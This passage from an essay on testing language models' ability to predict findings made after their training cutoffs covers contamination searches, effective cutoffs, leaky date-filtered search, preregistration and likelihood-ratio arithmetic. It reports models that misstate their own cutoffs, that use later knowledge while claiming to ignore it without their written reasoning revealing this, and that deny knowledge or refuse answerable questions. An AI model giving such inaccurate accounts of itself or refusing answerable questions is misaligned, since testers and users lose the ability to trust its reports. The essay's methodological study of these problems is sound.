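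Evans suggests stretching the supply of old text by having a model paraphrase it. A weaker vintage model could write the paraphrases to keep modern knowledge out. The paraphrases would give the larger model more practice with the same facts, but they could not supply practical knowledge that nobody wrote down. Cost is another obstacle. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, reports spending about $80 on a model with 340 million parameters, while Evans puts the cost of a leading model at $200 million or more. Luo and colleagues also expect leaks of modern knowledge to become harder to prevent as the corpora grow.

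Recent cutoffs would avoid much of this. Most of the best scientific text from 2021 is available, as is much of it from 1990. Researchers have already trained families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, although the largest has only 4 billion parameters, according to Luo and colleagues. Evans proposes training a large model on documents in date order and saving copies as it goes. This would cost much less than training a new model for each date, though the models might be slightly worse. A tester could ask a copy trained on text up to 2015 about thousands of later findings and measure how often it predicts them correctly, instead of waiting for it to produce one famous theory.

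Testers can also compare models with different cutoffs. Suppose a 1913 model and a 1946 model, built in the same way, answer questions that scientists settled between those dates, and guessing would get 20 percent right. If the later model gets 60 percent and the earlier one 20 percent, the earlier one has shown no ability to predict the findings. If the earlier model gets 50 percent, the tester should look for leaks and then try the same questions on a model with a 1900 cutoff.

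## Checking for leaks and calculating what a result is worth

If a 1913 model scored surprisingly well, a tester would look for modern footnotes and misdated volumes in its training text. With a commercial model, she has more to check and less access. She should check before she sees the score, because she will have little reason to keep looking if it is the one she hoped for. An answer can reach the model through its training text, early reports of a finding, pages it looks up during the test, or hints in the questions. She can rarely rule out all of these, so she also needs to calculate how much the remaining doubt matters.

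### Searching the training data

Some developers publish their training data, so a tester can search it for her questions, but searching for exact words is not enough. If the answer is that salt cost 150 crowns in Dunmarrow, the data could reveal it without the town's name or the figure, in a sentence such as "The last town on the north road paid two and a half times the quay price."

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such rewordings in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched all of its post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data for passages close in meaning to benchmark questions. They then used a language model to judge whether learning from each passage would be enough to solve the question. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of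 short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

A small error rate in the judge can greatly change the measured share of problems with at least one duplicate. With 100 candidate passages per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 1 percent of them would report a duplicate for about 63 percent of problems that had none. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors.

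Their training experiments are more worrying for a tester. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, roughly the rate they had estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. Passages that only resembled the puzzles had almost no effect. A tester should therefore search for her own questions and for others that follow the same pattern.

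Tools for finding leaks are improving. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that searches trillion-word collections for near-matches. It lists 36 contaminated or possibly contaminated test items that only a near-match search flagged, including one about direct and alternating current.

### Finding the effective cutoff

When the training data aren't public, the tester has to rely on dates. A model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge actually ends, can differ from the cutoff the developer states.

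*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured where each model's knowledge ends, using 9,000 four-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines and then stays at a low level, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
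|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

Sol's training data apparently included some facts from about three months after its stated cutoff, although resampling the questions sometimes moved the estimated cutoff back to March. The estimate also varied by subject. For Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic policy, so testers should estimate the cutoff using questions from their own field.

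Even measuring where a model's knowledge ends does not show that its training data contains no later text. Anthropic says Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable through February 2025, but that its training data runs to July 2025. A model that had learned 2 percent of a month's facts and guessed the rest would score about 26.5 percent on four-choice questions. With 200 questions, that score is too close to the 25 percent expected from guessing to tell the two apart, but the finding used in the test could still be among the facts the model had learned.

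A model's answer about its own training cutoff can be wrong, so asking for it is not enough to rule out leaks. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but it did well on questions about events up to late 2024.

The release date is safer than the stated training cutoff, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, because training a model on text written after its release would change its weights. The tester should still check the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Claude's system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

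### Early reports and later pages

The tester should date a finding by the first public text that revealed it. A journal may publish a result in July that the researchers posted as a preprint in January, described at a conference in March and announced in a press release in May. The tester should search for all of these, and for theses, datasets and trial registries. If the archivist told a local newspaper about the ledger before writing her article, the tester should use the newspaper's date.

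If the model can search the web during the test, it may find the answer there. Many testers rely on a search engine's date filter to prevent this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Google returned at least one page with a major leak for 71 percent of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81 percent. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo.

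Some sites had updated a page without changing its date, or displayed a false date. Some pages showed an old article beside links to new ones. A page could also leak the answer by omission. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of the leaks with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On 93 questions, an open model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major leaks. This difference probably overstates the usual effect of leaks, because the researchers chose questions for which Google had revealed the answer, and they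 removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside the leaks.

Correctly dated pages can also leak later information, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

### Hindcast and its frozen archive

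Searching a fixed copy of old text avoids most of these problems. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. They took their questions from 216 closed markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each market, they chose a date, usually about three weeks before it closed, and let the model search only posts and comments written before that date. The model then gave a probability that the answer would be "yes".

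They tested nine open models with and without the archive. Without it, five had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always says 50 percent. Searching the archive improved the scores of eight models, and the best, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching helped most with sports and awards but made forecasts about entertainment worse. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart, and the models took fans' enthusiasm as evidence that it would, though few songs do.

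Hindcast controls what a model can look up but not what it learned in training. The nine models tested hadn't learned the outcomes in training only because they were all older than the questions, so testing a newer model would require newer markets. The selection of markets may also have leaked information about the outcomes. Ye and colleagues kept markets for which the archive held strong evidence, and they measured its strength by looking for support for the outcome that occurred. If this favoured markets where the posts pointed to the right outcome, searching will look more useful than it would be for someone who can't choose questions with hindsight.

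### Hints in the questions

Questions about past events can give away their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a tester puts the question to a model in 2025. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10 percent in another allowed this kind of deduction. In a dataset that a language model had written from news reports, even weak classifiers could answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a certain block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless a body had been found there.

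A tester can look for such hints by showing a model only the answer options or by running a baseline such as the static word vectors.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A model told to forget everything after a certain date still answers using weights that contain whatever it learned from later text. The instruction changes only the prompt, so it does not make older questions a safe substitute when few clean ones remain.

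Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether quarterly growth in the US economy would exceed 2.5 percent, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6 percent of the time before 2010 and 98.0 percent afterwards. For quarters after its real training cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40 percent of the time, though there can have been only a few such quarters to test. Even a lower score after 2010 would not have shown that the model was forecasting without later information, because it might have known the answers and imitated a worse forecaster.

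*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The models did better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones, and an instruction to ignore later knowledge removed only 48 percent of the difference. The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data did not, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions new to both. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything from after the date in the instruction, so reading it did not expose the leak.

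Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. One prompt tells the model that today is 15 May 2005, gives the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate in a year's time. Another gives the same figures but says today is 15 February 2030. Both tell the model not to use knowledge from after 15 May 2002. A model that followed this instruction would have no information about either year beyond the figures in the prompt, so its two forecasts should be the same.

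The experimenters repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, asking three open models for 100 forecasts with each real and fake date. They did the same for growth and inflation. All three models failed for all three quantities. Given the figures for November 2008, for example, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates with the real date than with the fake one. With the real date, they usually treated the figures as the start of a recession, often without mentioning any later event.

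In another version, the instruction lets the model use everything up to the real date. All the models failed this too, but the result is harder to interpret because a model forecasting from May 2021 may legitimately know about the pandemic, and that knowledge would not apply in 2030. Still, some explanations contained clear leaks. When asked to forecast from August 2008, Qwen3 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

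A model could also fail because it reacts to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the forecast date within the future. This usually changed the forecasts much less than switching between real and fake dates did. Passing would not prove a model was free of leaks, because later knowledge might affect both forecasts equally.

Using an old model is better than asking a new one to disregard later events. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) treats 12 OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 as records of the public text of their time. The models' ratings of about 7,000 US companies were associated with later share returns. A tester who keeps old models can test them on new findings for years, but will learn only about those models' abilities.

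### How repeated use spoils a test

Even if the questions stay secret, a developer who keeps consulting the scores is fitting the model to the test.

Suppose a test has 40 independent four-choice questions, and a model that relies on association gets 55 percent right on average. Such a model has a 0.7 percent chance of getting 30 or more right. If a developer makes 100 such models, tests them all and keeps the best, the chance that it gets at least 30 right is about 52 percent, provided the models' scores are independent. Its correct answers are accommodations rather than predictions, because the developer chose the model for its score on these questions, even though none of them leaked. The chosen model needs to be tested again on new questions.

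### Mayo's severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Leaks and repeated use both make a test less severe.

Mayo, like Howson in his urn example, argues that data used to build a hypothesis can still support it well. She adds up the SAT scores of the students in her logic class, divides by the number of students and gets 1121. Her hypothesis that the class average is 1121 comes entirely from the data, and it was certain to pass, because her procedure would have produced a hypothesis that fitted the scores whatever they were. But the procedure could not have produced a false hypothesis.

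A model trained on the test questions will pass whether it has learned the rules or only a list of answers, so the test is a poor way to tell which it has learned.

Severity depends on how often a model without the structure would pass. Suppose that on the same 40 questions, a model with the right structure should average 85 percent, and the tester sets the pass mark at 33 correct answers. An association-based model that averages 55 percent would pass about once in 4,000 tests. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the questions leaked, and that a leak would raise this model's average to 85 percent. A model with that average passes about 76 percent of the time, so the chance of a false pass becomes 0.05 × 0.76 + 0.95 × 0.00025, which is about 3.8 percent, or roughly one test in 26.

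### The likelihood ratio and its ceiling

The tester also wants to know how far a particular score should change her mind. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the score under one explanation divided by its probability under another. If the model gets 33 right and 7 wrong, the number of ways to arrange the right and wrong answers is the same under both explanations and cancels out. This leaves

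$$R = \left(\frac{0.85}{0.55}\right)^{33}\left(\frac{0.15}{0.45}\right)^{7} \approx 790.$$

Each correct answer multiplies the ratio in favour of structure by about 1.55, and each wrong one divides it by 3. Someone who had given structure a 10 percent chance would now give it about 99 percent.

This calculation assumes that the questions did not leak. Let *q* be the probability that they did, and *A* the probability of scoring 33 with an average of 85 percent. If the questions leaked, a model without the structure scores 33 with probability *A*. If they did not, the probability is *A*/790. For a model with the structure it is *A* in either case, assuming that a leak would not change its average. The ratio is therefore

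$$\frac{A}{qA + (1-q)\dfrac{A}{790}} = \frac{1}{q + \dfrac{1-q}{790}}.$$

If *q* is 5 percent, the ratio falls from 790 to about 19.5, and the person who started at 10 percent should end at about 68 percent. If *q* is 0.5 percent, the ratio is about 160.

Adding questions makes 790 larger, which shrinks the second term in the denominator but leaves *q* unchanged. The ratio can therefore never exceed 1/*q*. This table shows what happens if the tester doubles the number of questions and the model does equally well.

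| Chance of a leak | 33 right out of 40 | 66 right out of 80 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 790 | 630,000 | none |
| 0.5% | 160 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% | 19.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In Maher's coin example, 99 correct calls were overwhelming evidence for the forecaster's method because nobody could have told her the results in advance. If there had been a 5 percent chance that somebody had, the calls would have supported her method by no more than 20 to 1. A tester who already has 40 questions and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the answers leaked would learn more by looking for leaks than by writing more questions.

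The ceiling applies to a leak that affects all the questions at once, such as a copy of the whole test in the training data. If each question had a separate 5 percent chance of leaking, a model without the structure would average only 56.5 percent, and the ratio would still be about 410. It therefore helps to take questions from many unrelated sources, so that no single document can reveal them all.

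The ratio also depends on the kind of leak. If the model had memorized the answers and averaged 98 percent, a score of 33 out of 40 would be about 12,000 times less probable than if it averaged 85 percent. The seven mistakes would therefore be good evidence against such a leak. A partial leak that produces a believable score is harder to rule out.

Finally, the ratio compares only the two explanations the tester wrote down. If a model relying on association would get 70 percent right, the same score favours structure by less than 5 to 1, even with no leak. The tester should measure this baseline rather than guess it.

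### When the model fails

A low score needs the same scrutiny. If the model gets 24 right, the ratio is about 1,250 to 1 in favour of association. But a model with the structure might also score badly because the tester asked in the wrong way. If there is a 20 percent chance that this would pull its average down to 55 percent, the same formula gives a ratio of only about 5 to 1. Doubt about the method of asking therefore limits how much a low score can show, as doubt about novelty does for a high score.

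Refusals are one cause of such failures. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47 percent of the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, although its stated cutoff was January 2025. The prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it did not know, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, but gave the correct date when told that its knowledge extended to November of that year. It may have guessed the date, since newspapers had discussed the visit beforehand. A tester should require an answer, try several wordings on practice questions, and fix the wording before the real test.

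Ambiguous questions also lower the scores of good models. If the answer key is wrong for 4 of the 40 questions, a model that knows 85 percent of the answers will score about 31 instead of 34. That reduces the ratio in its favour from about 3,700 to about 37. Several specialists should therefore answer or review the questions independently before any model sees them. For FinCutBench, three experts reviewed a sample of 126 questions, and each question got at least two approvals.

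Related questions can make either result look stronger than it is. Suppose the 40 questions cover ten findings, with four questions on each, and a model that understands a finding gets all four right while one that doesn't gets all four wrong. A score of 32 then amounts to 8 findings out of 10. Treating the questions as independent gives a ratio of about 170 to 1 in favor of structure, but the correct ratio is 3.6 to 1. The tester should therefore count findings instead of questions. In FinCutBench, Li and colleagues similarly group questions that test the same fact.

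Without a human baseline, she can't tell a weak model from an impossible question. A score of 25 percent would be disappointing if specialists with the same information got 80 percent, but not if they got 20 percent, as they did on SciPredict. The people need to work from the same evidence as the model, at the same date. Ye and colleagues recorded each market's price when the model made its forecast, which gives a human estimate for comparison. The comparison means little if the model has read the human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues note, for example, that people had been betting on AI's results in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and explaining their reasons online, since 2023.

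### Registering the forecasts

A tester who has seen the results can nearly always find something impressive in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study, discussed by Leslie Kish in 1959, that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Mayo holds that a hypothesis picked from such a list afterwards has not passed a severe test. Similarly, a tester who scores a model in 20 subjects and reports only the best score makes a false pass much more likely.

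She can prevent this by publishing her plan before the test. The plan should include the questions (or a digital fingerprint of them, if they must stay secret), the wording, the number of attempts, the marking rules, the score expected under each explanation, and her estimate of *q*. Otherwise, people's judgments afterwards of how likely a leak was will depend on whether they like the result.

Registration does not remove leaks or repair bad questions. But the researcher can guard against leaks by recording the model's answers before anyone knows the results. If the archivist has not yet opened the ledger, and it holds the only record of the price for Dunmarrow, the model's training text cannot contain that price.
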